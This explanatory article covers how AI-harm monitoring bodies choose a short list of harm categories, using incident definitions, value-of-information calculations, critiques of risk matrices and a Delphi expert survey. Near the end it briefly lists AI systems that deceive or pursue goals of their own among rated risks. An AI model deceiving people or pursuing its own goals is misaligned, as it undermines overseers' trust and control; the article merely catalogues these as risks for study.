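# Selecting which AI harm categories to monitor under limited resources

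## What a monitoring body must decide, and why its list is short

Monitoring AI harm means collecting and assessing information, year after year, about damage that AI systems cause or might cause. Government regulators, publicly funded safety institutes, independent incident databases and the risk teams of AI companies all do this work, and all face more kinds of harm than they have staff to follow. Researchers can easily list hundreds of AI risks, but monitoring even one, such as fraud with cloned voices, means finding cases, checking them, looking for a trend and reporting the result to somebody who can act on it. A monitoring body can do this properly for only a few harm categories, which are named types of harm that it counts or assesses as one unit. The categories it chooses make up its monitoring list.

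### Who monitors, and what each can see

Regulators learn what the law requires companies to tell them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found only two jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (systems with many uses, such as large language models) as of July 2025. China requires companies to report illegal content to the government, and the European Union's AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. A regulator can demand answers and impose penalties. However, Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries, from aviation to pesticides, and concluded that one system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes.

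Safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test AI models, in some cases before release. Their tests show what a model can do under test conditions, but much less about what people later do with it. Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI in use. The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public, which human reviewers vet. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that crawls the web for news reports and classifies them. Both depend on someone noticing the harm and making it public. In *AI Incidents*, the OECD expects the incidents in media and academic publications to be only a small subset of the total.

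Private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, according to *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). But each developer sees only part of what happens. In a voice fraud case, the software company may have a log of the request for synthetic speech, the bank has a record of the transfer, and the police have a complaint if the victim files one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public because each has gaps on its own. It cites American healthcare, where relying on voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

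### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Suppose a fraudster copies a young woman's voice from a video she posted, calls her mother and plays a plea for bail money in that voice, and the mother sends $9,000. AARP, the American association for older people, lists such "family in distress" calls among the AI scams that the FBI now reports.

The call is an AI incident as defined by Perset and Aranda (2024) in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD. They define an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. The call qualifies even though the voice software worked as its makers intended, because "use" includes deliberate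 misuse.

If the mother hangs up, rings her daughter and keeps her money, the call is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, which they define as anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Wei and Heim count a near miss as a kind of incident and use "hazard" for a condition of the system that makes incidents possible, such as a cloning tool that never checks whether the speaker has consented. Two databases using these different definitions would report different totals for the same month of telephone calls. The OECD's narrower sense of "incident" is safer for a body that wants to count harm, because it excludes near misses.

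Even that line needs care. Perset and Aranda include psychological harm under harm to health, so a mother who paid nothing but slept badly for weeks has arguably suffered an incident. A monitoring body settles such questions with a case definition, a fixed set of criteria for deciding whether an event belongs to the category.

Severity is how bad the harm is. The OECD's scale runs from incident through serious incident (a death, for example, or serious harm to property) to disaster, which disrupts the functioning of a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious, and they allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Accumulation matters a good deal for fraud. Wei and Heim cite a single AI-assisted scam that took $25.6 million, but 10,000 scam calls that took $9,000 each would total $90 million, and no single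 call would stand out.

To turn a count into a rate, a monitoring body also needs an exposure denominator, a measure of how much people use a technology. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) gave AI its own section for the first time in its report for 2025, with 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the totals for all complaints as 1,008,597 and $20.877 billion, so AI figured in about 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. These shares of the FBI's caseload do not show how often voice cloning ends in fraud. Measuring that would require the number of cloned-voice calls, or at least the volume of synthetic speech that people generate. Without such a figure, a doubling of complaints next year could mean more calls, more persuasive calls,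 or more victims who think to mention AI.

### From a catalogue to a list

The AI Risk Repository, a public database at MIT, illustrates how much knowing about risks differs from choosing among them. For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched the literature and asked experts for documents that classify AI risks. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 such frameworks and sorted 1,506 of them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The others lacked detail or did not describe a risk. The subdomains include unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, overreliance on AI, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

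This is a valuable check against forgetting something, since the average framework in the collection covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, but it does not rank the risks by importance. Slattery and colleagues did not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, and they say the field still needs to assess likelihood and severity. System safety appears in over 75% of the frameworks, risks from several AI systems interacting in 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. These percentages are a poor substitute for a ranking because they measure what the writers of frameworks have written about, and a new danger would start near zero however grave it was.

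A monitoring body also cannot simply adopt the 24 subdomains as its units. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists one as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which covers voice fraud, academic plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating sexual imagery. It is hard to think of one case definition or data source that would work for all of these. Other subdomains have no cases to count because they describe capabilities, or background conditions such as competition between developers and failures of governance. Bodies that exchange data would do better to identify subdomains by name than by number, because fraud is 4.2 on the project's website and 4.3 in the paper.

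*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also does not rank risks. It draws 13 categories of society-wide risk from 86 academic papers and lists them alphabetically, because their relative importance may vary with context and over time. The risks were not assessed for plausibility in the review behind the taxonomy.

### What it costs to follow one category

A category on a monitoring list needs a case definition, a source of data, analysts, and someone able to act on what they find. Even voice fraud, which has identifiable victims and losses in dollars, is expensive to monitor.

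The case definition has to say how to establish that a voice was synthetic. The FBI's figure covers complaints that referenced AI, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains, and the bureau warns that it may be too low. Victims are less likely to mention a clone if it is convincing. The figure may also include cases where a victim mistook a talented human impostor for AI. The total covers more than voice fraud. iTnews attributes $632 million of the $893 million to investment scams, some of which may involve cloned voices, though many probably do not. The complaint centre (IC3) sorts its main statistics by type of scheme, and the ten costliest in its brochure include business email compromise, romance fraud and government impersonation, any of which could involve a cloned voice.

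Good data usually comes from several sources. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which estimated that 91% of them reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Good coverage took this many sources even though the collisions leave physical evidence and happen in a closely regulated industry, neither of which is true of voice fraud.

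Someone must also read the reports that come in. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, narrows 88 possible items of information about an incident to 29, of which seven are mandatory. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of the FBI's 22,364 AI complaints would need about 3,700 hours, or roughly two working years, and those are one country's reports from one channel. The work of checking grows with the number of reports. Stanford HAI points out that reporting systems need not involve massive new spending or new agencies, since governments can start small and expand, but this applies to opening a channel rather than to checking what it receives. Automation helps more with finding reports than with establishing whether a recording is genuine.

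The other requirements are useful only if the last one is met. HSToday describes an FBI initiative that had notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by more than $500 million. If a body could not warn victims itself, or pass its findings to a bank, telephone company or police force that could, it would have spent the same money on analysis without preventing any losses.

The list is short because monitoring each category takes resources. If a unit of six analysts tried to follow all 24 of MIT's subdomains, each subdomain would get a quarter of one analyst's time.

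### Five decisions

To narrow a catalogue of harms to a monitoring list, a body must decide what counts as one item, which selection criteria to use, who will judge the items, how many to include and when to review the list.

A monitoring body must decide whether to list harms, capabilities or events. Voice fraud, for example, could be listed as money lost to impersonation, as the ability of software to reproduce a voice from a short sample, or as a particular call on a particular day. The choice determines what evidence the body collects. With a list of harms or events, it counts cases after people have been hurt, which shows who they are. AARP reports, for instance, that older adults bore $352 million of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Counting is useless, though, for a harm that must not happen even once. If no one has yet used AI to make a biological weapon, that is no evidence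 that the danger is small. For such harms, the body needs a list of dangerous capabilities, which it checks by testing models against set levels before any harm occurs. Stanford HAI stresses, however, that tests cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in real use.

A body that ranks both kinds of entry together by number of cases will fill its list with fraud and leave out weapons. It does better to keep two lists or reserve places for each kind. Some harms fit neither kind, such as a gradual loss of trust in recorded speech. This is a standing condition, meaning a continuing, widespread and mostly mild harm with no single event to report. A body that wanted to follow it would have to measure it, for example with repeated surveys. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks* suggests that standing conditions are common at the scale of whole societies, where harm tends to build up gradually.

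The usual criteria are severity, frequency, trend and whether anyone can act on the findings, and they often conflict. Voice fraud scores high on frequency and scope for action but low on worst-case severity, while AI-assisted bioterrorism is close to the reverse. Data alone cannot settle how much weight each criterion deserves, because that is partly a question of values, so it matters who judges. Fraud investigators know which schemes are spreading, and machine-learning researchers have a better idea of what next year's models will do, but neither group has special authority on how to weigh the loss of a pensioner's savings against a small chance of mass death.

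It is sensible to decide how many categories to monitor before ranking them. Once they are ranked, there will always be a good case for adding the category just below the cutoff, and each addition takes analysts away from the categories ranked higher.

When a monitoring body reviews its list, it has to balance covering new harms against keeping categories stable enough to measure trends. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records growth from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025, so a list left unreviewed in that time could easily have missed something. But the FBI, which has no earlier AI section to compare with its 2025 figures, would never be able to measure a trend if it redrew the category every year.

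Several kinds of evidence can inform these decisions. Decision theory deals with how to divide a fixed budget. Expert surveys, including one of 272 experts, provide estimates of likelihood and severity where records are thin. Researchers have also tested experimentally how far group rankings can be trusted. Public-health agencies have scored diseases against weighted criteria and have long decided which ones doctors must report. For AI, there are incident records and the lists that legislators and developers have already adopted.

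## The theory of choosing under a budget

The most harmful category may be a poor one to monitor if nobody would act on the results. Suppose that AI-generated falsehoods do more damage each year than cloned-voice fraud, but a better measure of them wouldn't change what anyone does. A bank that learned of a new kind of scam call, however, could start holding suspicious transfers the same week. An analyst would then prevent more harm by monitoring the fraud.

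The value of monitoring a category is its expected harm, times the chance that monitoring changes a decision, times the share of the harm that the changed decision prevents. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, bases expected risk on the probability of each outcome and the size of its consequences. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion disaster is therefore an expected harm of $500 million a year. The other two factors depend on who will read the findings and what they can do about them.

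### What information is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the gain from learning more before choosing. In a hypothetical case, a banking regulator must decide whether to make banks hold large transfers for a day. Losses to cloned-voice fraud next year have an 80% chance of being $100 million and a 20% chance of being $1,000 million. The hold would halve the losses but cost customers $150 million in delays. Expected losses are $280 million, so the hold would save $140 million on average. That is $10 million less than it would cost, so the regulator should reject it.

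If the regulator knew in advance whether a year would be bad, it would impose the hold only in bad years, when the hold saves $500 million and costs $150 million, a gain of $350 million. One year in five is bad, so knowing in advance is worth an average of $70 million a year. This is the most that any monitoring programme could be worth to this decision, and Bennett, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *When to monitor and when to act*, call it by its standard name, the expected value of perfect information.

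Monitoring is imperfect in practice. Suppose it catches 80% of coming surges and raises a false alarm before 10% of quiet years. The regulator then has a 16% chance of a correct alarm, which gains $350 million, and an 8% chance of a false one, which loses $100 million. Monitoring is worth $56 million minus $8 million, or $48 million, before subtracting its own cost. Bennett and colleagues take that cost out of the budget for action, since an organization can spend so much on monitoring that it has too little left to respond.

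Now suppose the hold costs customers only $20 million. It saves at least that much even in a quiet year, so the regulator should impose it at once. Monitoring would not improve this decision, although the fraud is just as harmful as before.

The three-factor formula is a shortcut for this kind of calculation, but it leaves out the cost of the response and assumes that monitoring is as likely to change a decision in a quiet year as in a bad one. With the $150 million hold, the shortcut gives 24% × 50% × $280 million, or $34 million of averted losses. The full calculation gives $84 million of averted losses, because most alarms come before surges, and then subtracts $36 million for the expected cost of the hold. The shortcut is therefore likely to undervalue harms that arrive in waves.

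The chance of changing a decision is the hardest factor to estimate. *Monitoring does not always count* (McDonald-Madden, Baxter and colleagues, 2010) offers conservation managers a series of questions about it, and three of the paper's cases have different answers. Killer whales off western Canada declined between 1995 and 2001 for poorly understood reasons, so the paper recommends research into the causes before any more counting. Florida scrub jays need shrubs one to two metres high, and managers burn the scrub when it grows taller, so measuring the shrubs leads directly to a decision. For Tasmanian devils, which suffer from a contagious facial cancer, the number of sick animals does not alter the plan, but nobody knows which treatment of the population works best, so monitoring is useful for comparing interventions.

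Fraud is like the scrub example if a bank has agreed to act when complaints exceed some level. False information is closer to the whale example, because better figures would not help anyone decide what to do. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever* (2026) reports a blunt version of the test, in which a monitoring programme may not be worth having if nobody can say how a data point would change a specific decision. Bennett and colleagues mention threatened species that people kept monitoring until the species went extinct.

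However, the test is too strict to apply to everything a monitoring body does. Bennett and colleagues concede that their method cannot value the discovery of a threat nobody had thought of, and McDonald-Madden and colleagues know of no rigorous way to evaluate long-term monitoring for such threats. This gap is serious for AI, where research on harms tends to lag behind deployment, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). Even a failed attempt to measure a harm can be useful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) keeps an "Unclassifiable" result because it exposes missing data on a known harm. A monitoring body can reasonably reserve some staff time for open-ended searching and leave that time out of the calculation that follows.

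### Six categories and six analysts

The table applies the formula to six categories. The figures are illustrative, and the dollar values assume an agreed way to convert deaths, distress and lost benefits into money. The biological attack has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $500 billion, and the attack on a power grid has a one-in-50 chance of costing $20 billion. The body has six analysts, enough for about three categories.

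| Category | Expected harm a year ($m) | Chance of changing a decision | Share of harm averted | Value of monitoring ($m) | Analysts needed | Value per analyst ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 1,200 | 5% | 2% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Fraud | 900 | 40% | 10% | 36 | 3 | 12 |
| AI-assisted biological attack | 500 | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| AI-assisted grid attack | 400 | 30% | 25% | 30 | 2 | 15 |
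| Biased benefit decisions | 200 | 30% | 20% | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 100 | 50% | 40% | 20 | 1 | 20 |

If the body ranks categories by expected harm, it monitors false information, fraud and biological attack, and averts about $47 million in harm a year. If it ranks them by value per analyst, it monitors sexual deepfakes, grid attack and fraud, and averts $86 million. Sexual deepfakes are the least harmful of the six categories, but they rank first by value per analyst because monitoring them needs few analysts and platforms can take the images down.

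Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most value into a limited space. Bennett and colleagues trace the method of ranking items by value per unit of budget to George Dantzig in 1957, and they warn that it can be inefficient when single items are large compared with the budget. This is true of monitoring lists. With five analysts instead of six, a body working down the ranking would choose deepfakes and grid attack, then biased decisions because fraud would no longer fit, averting a total of $62 million. Grid attack and fraud together also need five analysts but avert $66 million, so the best list omits deepfakes, the top-ranked category. Six candidates have only 64 possible combinations, so a spreadsheet can check them all.

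The inputs are guesses, but some of them could be badly wrong without changing the list. The chance that monitoring fraud changes a decision could fall from 40% to about 15% before fraud lost its place to biased decisions and false information. The estimate for biological attack needs more care, because a body cannot determine from past cases whether the annual probability is one in 1,000 or a little over three in 1,000, and at the higher figure biological attack would displace grid attack.

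### Splitting, merging and overlap

How the body divides harms into categories can determine their ranking. Suppose it splits fraud into investment scams, impersonation calls and romance scams, each with $300 million of expected harm and each needing one analyst. In the ranking by expected harm, fraud drops from second place to a three-way tie for fourth. False information and the two attacks take five analysts, which leaves one analyst for a single kind of fraud, even though total losses are unchanged. An advocate can therefore improve a harm's chance of making the list by defining it broadly.

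Ranking by value per analyst is less prone to this problem, because splitting a category divides the analysts it needs as well as its harm. If each kind of fraud contributed a third of the $36 million, all three would keep the old score of $12 million per analyst. Splitting can even improve the list. Suppose $30 million of the value comes from impersonation calls, which banks can interrupt, and only $6 million from the other two kinds. The body could then assign one analyst to impersonation calls and move the other two to biased decisions. Its six analysts would avert $92 million in harm instead of $86 million.

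The gain from splitting a category depends on whether the monitoring work can be split too. If impersonation calls alone needed two analysts, because finding them meant reading every complaint, the best list would avert only $81 million and the body should keep the broad category. A sensible rule is to split a category when its parts lead to different decisions and to merge categories that share both a data source and a decision.

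Practitioners mostly merge related risks. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, says that his lists of more than 200 risks have always shrunk to between 30 and 50 once he analysed them, and that treating the ten highest priorities well usually deals with the next 20 too. This is one consultant's experience, but if it holds for AI harms, work on many of the lower-ranked harms in a long list duplicates work done for the higher-ranked ones.

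Overlap between categories can waste a place even on a short list, because adding up their separate values counts some of the averted harm twice. Suppose somebody proposes "voice cloning" as a seventh category, which would need two analysts and avert $32 million of harm on its own. Adding the separate values makes fraud, voice cloning and sexual deepfakes the best combination, at $88 million. But $28 million of the value of monitoring voice cloning comes from warnings to banks that the fraud analysts would send anyway, so this list would avert only $60 million, compared with $86 million for the list that includes grid attack.

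The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, makes a related objection to working down a ranked list. He argues that when the benefits of different activities are uncertain but correlated, scoring each one separately fails to find the best set, so an organisation should choose the whole set together. For example, if three categories on a monitoring list all relied on one detector of synthetic speech, monitoring would fail for all three when new software defeated it. An organisation can catch both problems by recalculating what each remaining candidate would add after each category it selects.

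### What is wrong with risk matrices

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a table that plots frequency against severity and colours each cell, usually from green for low risk to red for high. The World Health Organization uses one for outbreaks and other acute public-health events. Of the columns of figures in the example, a matrix reflects only the first, expected harm, so the body would choose the $47 million list even if its matrix were perfect.

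Cox (2008) argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that matrices also rank expected harm poorly. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, fewer than 10%), because very different risks share a cell. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two fuel leaks, one of an ounce five times an hour and the other of ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, so the larger spill would be rated the higher risk. But five ounces an hour is 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is more than five times as much fuel.

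Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events tend to be rarer. In his two-by-two example, both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and every hazard lies on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.375 and a frequency of 0.375 is rated low on both scales, so it counts as a low risk. Its expected harm is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.1 is rated high on severity alone, so it counts as a medium risk, but its expected harm is only 0.065. Every medium risk on the line has less expected harm than every low risk. The matrix therefore always ranks a medium and a low risk in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would rank them correctly half the time.

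Negative correlation does not guarantee this result. If the line were frequency = 1.2 − severity, its middle would pass through the high-risk cell, and the matrix would correctly rank the largest risks highest. The danger of misranking is greatest when moderately frequent, moderately severe harms fall just below both thresholds. Frequency and severity are probably negatively correlated for AI harms, as fraud and biological attack illustrate. Whether a particular matrix misranks these harms depends on where its designers set the thresholds.

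Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that it at least separates the highest risks from the lowest. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains his three requirements. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, a gradual rise in both ratings must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red, and cells that contain equal risks must share a colour as far as possible. The lowest-frequency row and the lowest-severity column must therefore be entirely green. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours satisfies all three requirements.

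An AI-enabled biological attack with a one-in-1,000 chance each year belongs in the bottom row, so a consistent matrix shows it as green however many people it might kill. Designers who colour the high-severity end of that row red are giving catastrophe extra weight instead of ranking by expected harm. They may be right to, but the matrix does not record how much weight they gave or why. Inconsistent colouring is common. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reports that in most of the oil-industry papers in one review, some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

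People who use matrices have replied to Cox in several ways. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested his claim on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's condition requires, yet the matrix put every medium risk above every low one. Vatanpour and colleagues found the error Cox predicted only after they fitted a curve to the data and generated four hypothetical infections from it. Two of these fell in a medium cell with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus in a low cell had an estimated risk of 10. The matrix did lose detail in the real data, where the low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The paper concludes that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. The test shows that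 Cox's reversal is not inevitable, but 12 infections are too few to show how often it happens.

Talbot defends matrices more firmly. He says that critics choose badly designed examples, that almost nobody uses a two-by-two matrix, and that under the international standard ISO 31000 organisations allocate resources later, after a fuller evaluation. He also points out that Cox only recommended caution. These are fair points about good practice. His claim that negative correlation is a problem for every method of risk assessment is less convincing, because multiplying the actual quantities ranks the fuel leaks correctly. His observation that many successful organisations use matrices does not show that the matrices helped them.

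Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, accept the criticisms and try to repair risk matrices for Australia's weather service. One change is to define severity as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse" instead of using separate bands. Suppose a forecaster gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain, and the lowest warning needs 10%. With separate bands nobody gets a warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Yet an 11% chance of moderate rain with no chance of anything worse would trigger one. The nested definitions remove this anomaly, and forecasters can score their predictions against what happened. An AI monitoring body could easily copy the definitions. The scoring needs numerical forecasts and frequent outcomes, so it could work for fraud but not for biological attacks, which are too rare.

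Users of a risk matrix also cannot add risks together, according to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, so no number of low risks amounts to a medium one. If a body splits a medium-risk category into five low-risk ones, it cannot use the matrix to combine them into a medium risk again.

### Total harm, catastrophe or particular groups

The calculation so far has treated every dollar of expected harm alike. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that defining a risk requires stating how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, as well as the outcome and its probability. People who accepted every figure in the table could therefore still want to monitor different harms. In AI policy, the sharpest disagreement is over whether to prioritize possible catastrophes or the people AI is already harming.

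The case for minimising total expected harm is that it gives a lost dollar or a death the same weight whoever the victim is. Over many years and categories, a body that follows this rule will also prevent more harm than one that favours one kind of harm. The rule also makes people state their estimates, so that others can correct them. In the example, it selects sexual deepfakes, grid attack and fraud.

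Those who would put catastrophe first reply that averages are a reliable guide only over many repetitions. Society can recover from a bad year for fraud, but it may not recover from an engineered pandemic. Ordinary harms also produce complaints, lawsuits and news stories, so somebody will probably notice them even if the monitoring body does not. There may be no smaller cases to learn from before a biological attack. Suppose the body gives priority to any category that could cause more than $10 billion of damage in one event. Biological attack and grid attack would then take four analysts, the other two would go to sexual deepfakes and false information, and fraud would not be monitored. False information might deserve priority too, because the experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave it, on average, a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm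 between 2025 and 2030.

The weak point of this position is its probability estimates. Wall reports research in which people treated chances below about 5% as if they were zero, so there is little reason to trust anyone's sense of the difference between one in 1,000 and three in 1,000. An advocate who is free to choose both a tiny probability and an enormous loss can put almost any harm at the top of the list. Ordinary psychology also does not support giving catastrophes extra weight. In the models of preference that Wall recommends, the pain of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. With a typical exponent of 0.7, a loss 1,000 times as large counts only about 126 times as much. Defenders of catastrophe-first lists have to argue that people ought to care more about extreme losses than they do in these models.

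Those who would monitor harms to particular groups first argue that a total doesn't show who is harmed. *CENTRY* notes that the same risk can harm some groups of users more severely than others, and a $9,000 theft may ruin a pensioner but barely affect a wealthy investor. People with little money or influence are also less likely to report harm, so records may understate it. And since these harms are happening now, a monitoring body can check whether its work reduces them.

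Suppose the body triples the weight of harm to benefit claimants, to the women and girls who are the main targets of sexual deepfakes, and to older victims of fraud, who bear about 40% of AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Biased decisions then replace grid attack on the list, joining fraud and sexual deepfakes. A weight of two would leave the original list unchanged, because biased decisions overtake grid attack only above 2.5. Choosing between two and three is a value judgment, and so is choosing which groups get the extra weight, since residents of a city without electricity could reasonably ask why their losses count for less.

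| What the body puts first | Best list for six analysts | Expected harm averted, unweighted ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | Sexual deepfakes, grid attack, fraud | 86 |
| Protection against catastrophe | Biological attack, grid attack, sexual deepfakes, false information | 61 |
| Harm to particular groups | Fraud, sexual deepfakes, biased decisions | 68 |

Sexual deepfakes are on all three lists, so the dispute is over where to assign the other five analysts. In this example, protecting against catastrophe means failing to avert about $25 million a year in other harm, and the figure for giving priority to particular groups is $18 million. Either trade-off may be justified. Outsiders can see and debate these trade-offs if the body publishes its estimates and weights, but not if it publishes only a coloured grid.

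## Expert surveys: the Delphi method applied to AI harms

The estimates of expected harm in the last section were illustrative. To make real ones, a monitoring body can start from complaints for fraud, but it has no past cases of AI-assisted biological attacks to count, so for the latter it has to ask experts. In a meeting, junior experts may defer to senior ones, and the first figure anyone mentions may influence all the others. The Delphi method, a survey in several anonymous rounds, lets experts learn from one another's reasons without these pressures.

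### How a Delphi survey works

The organisers write the questions and recruit a panel. In the first round, each expert answers alone, giving ratings or estimates and the reasons for them. The organisers then send the whole panel the spread of answers and the reasons, without names. In the second round, the experts keep or revise their answers. The organisers may repeat the exchange before reporting the final answers as the panel's judgement.

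Suppose an organization asks three experts how much Americans will lose to cloned-voice fraud next year, and they answer $200 million, $300 million and $5 billion. The third expert explains in her comments that she counted every scam in which a criminal used AI for anything, including writing emails. Once she sees how the others read the question, she lowers her estimate to $400 million, which resolves a disagreement that was only about wording. If she had answered $5 billion because she knew of losses that banks don't publish, her comment might have persuaded the other two to raise their estimates instead. But the procedure cannot prevent her from changing her answer simply because it differs from the others. Researchers have run experiments to test whether revision makes answers more accurate.

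Some organisers use a variant called a Policy Delphi to map disagreement instead of reducing it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used it to question 29 European specialists in AI policy in mid-2024. Because they wanted a wide range of opinion, they let new people join for the second round and passed on only general findings from the first. Only 12 people answered both rounds, so the study provides little evidence of how anyone's views changed. Experts may also be unable to put options in a clear order. Several panellists found the ranking questions difficult because they considered many of the options equally important, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking from the second round.

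### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a more conventional and much larger Delphi survey, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The team recruited experts from its own database, through nominations by participants, through professional networks and through a public self-nomination form. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team could track response rates only for people in its database and nominated colleagues. Of the 826 people it invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

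The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's ratings and the anonymous comments, in some cases with an AI-generated summary. The questionnaire already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave those answers unchanged.

Apart from one question on overall concern, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

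| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
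| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would sway the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

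The points give two measures, the probability of catastrophe and the mean severity. An expert who puts 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points on the five levels gives a mean severity of 3.45 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another who puts 5 points on minor, 45 on substantial and 50 on severe also gives a mean of 3.45, but no chance of catastrophe. A body worried about extreme events would therefore want to see each expert's probability of catastrophe as well as the mean.

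The experts also rated seven kinds of actor, including developers, users and governments, from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus when at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and a majority were on the median itself. (The paper gives this majority as over 60% in one place and over 50% in another.) If the median was 4, for example, at least 90% of experts had to answer 3, 4 or 5, and most experts had to answer 4.

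By this rule, the experts agreed on 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the rule itself. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the panel must have chosen 5, which nearly meets the majority condition, whereas the median can be 3 even if few experts chose 3.

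The panel considered users and the affected public most vulnerable, and governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible. It rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. These answers could help a monitoring body decide where to look for data and who should receive its findings. The study did not test for consensus on severity, since standard thresholds do not suit answers given as distributions. The severity ranking is therefore an average of views that may differ widely, and the experts disagreed most about how much weight to give catastrophe.

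### Five risks almost level at the top

The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
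| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities of AI systems that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, accident or the systems' own goals. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other.

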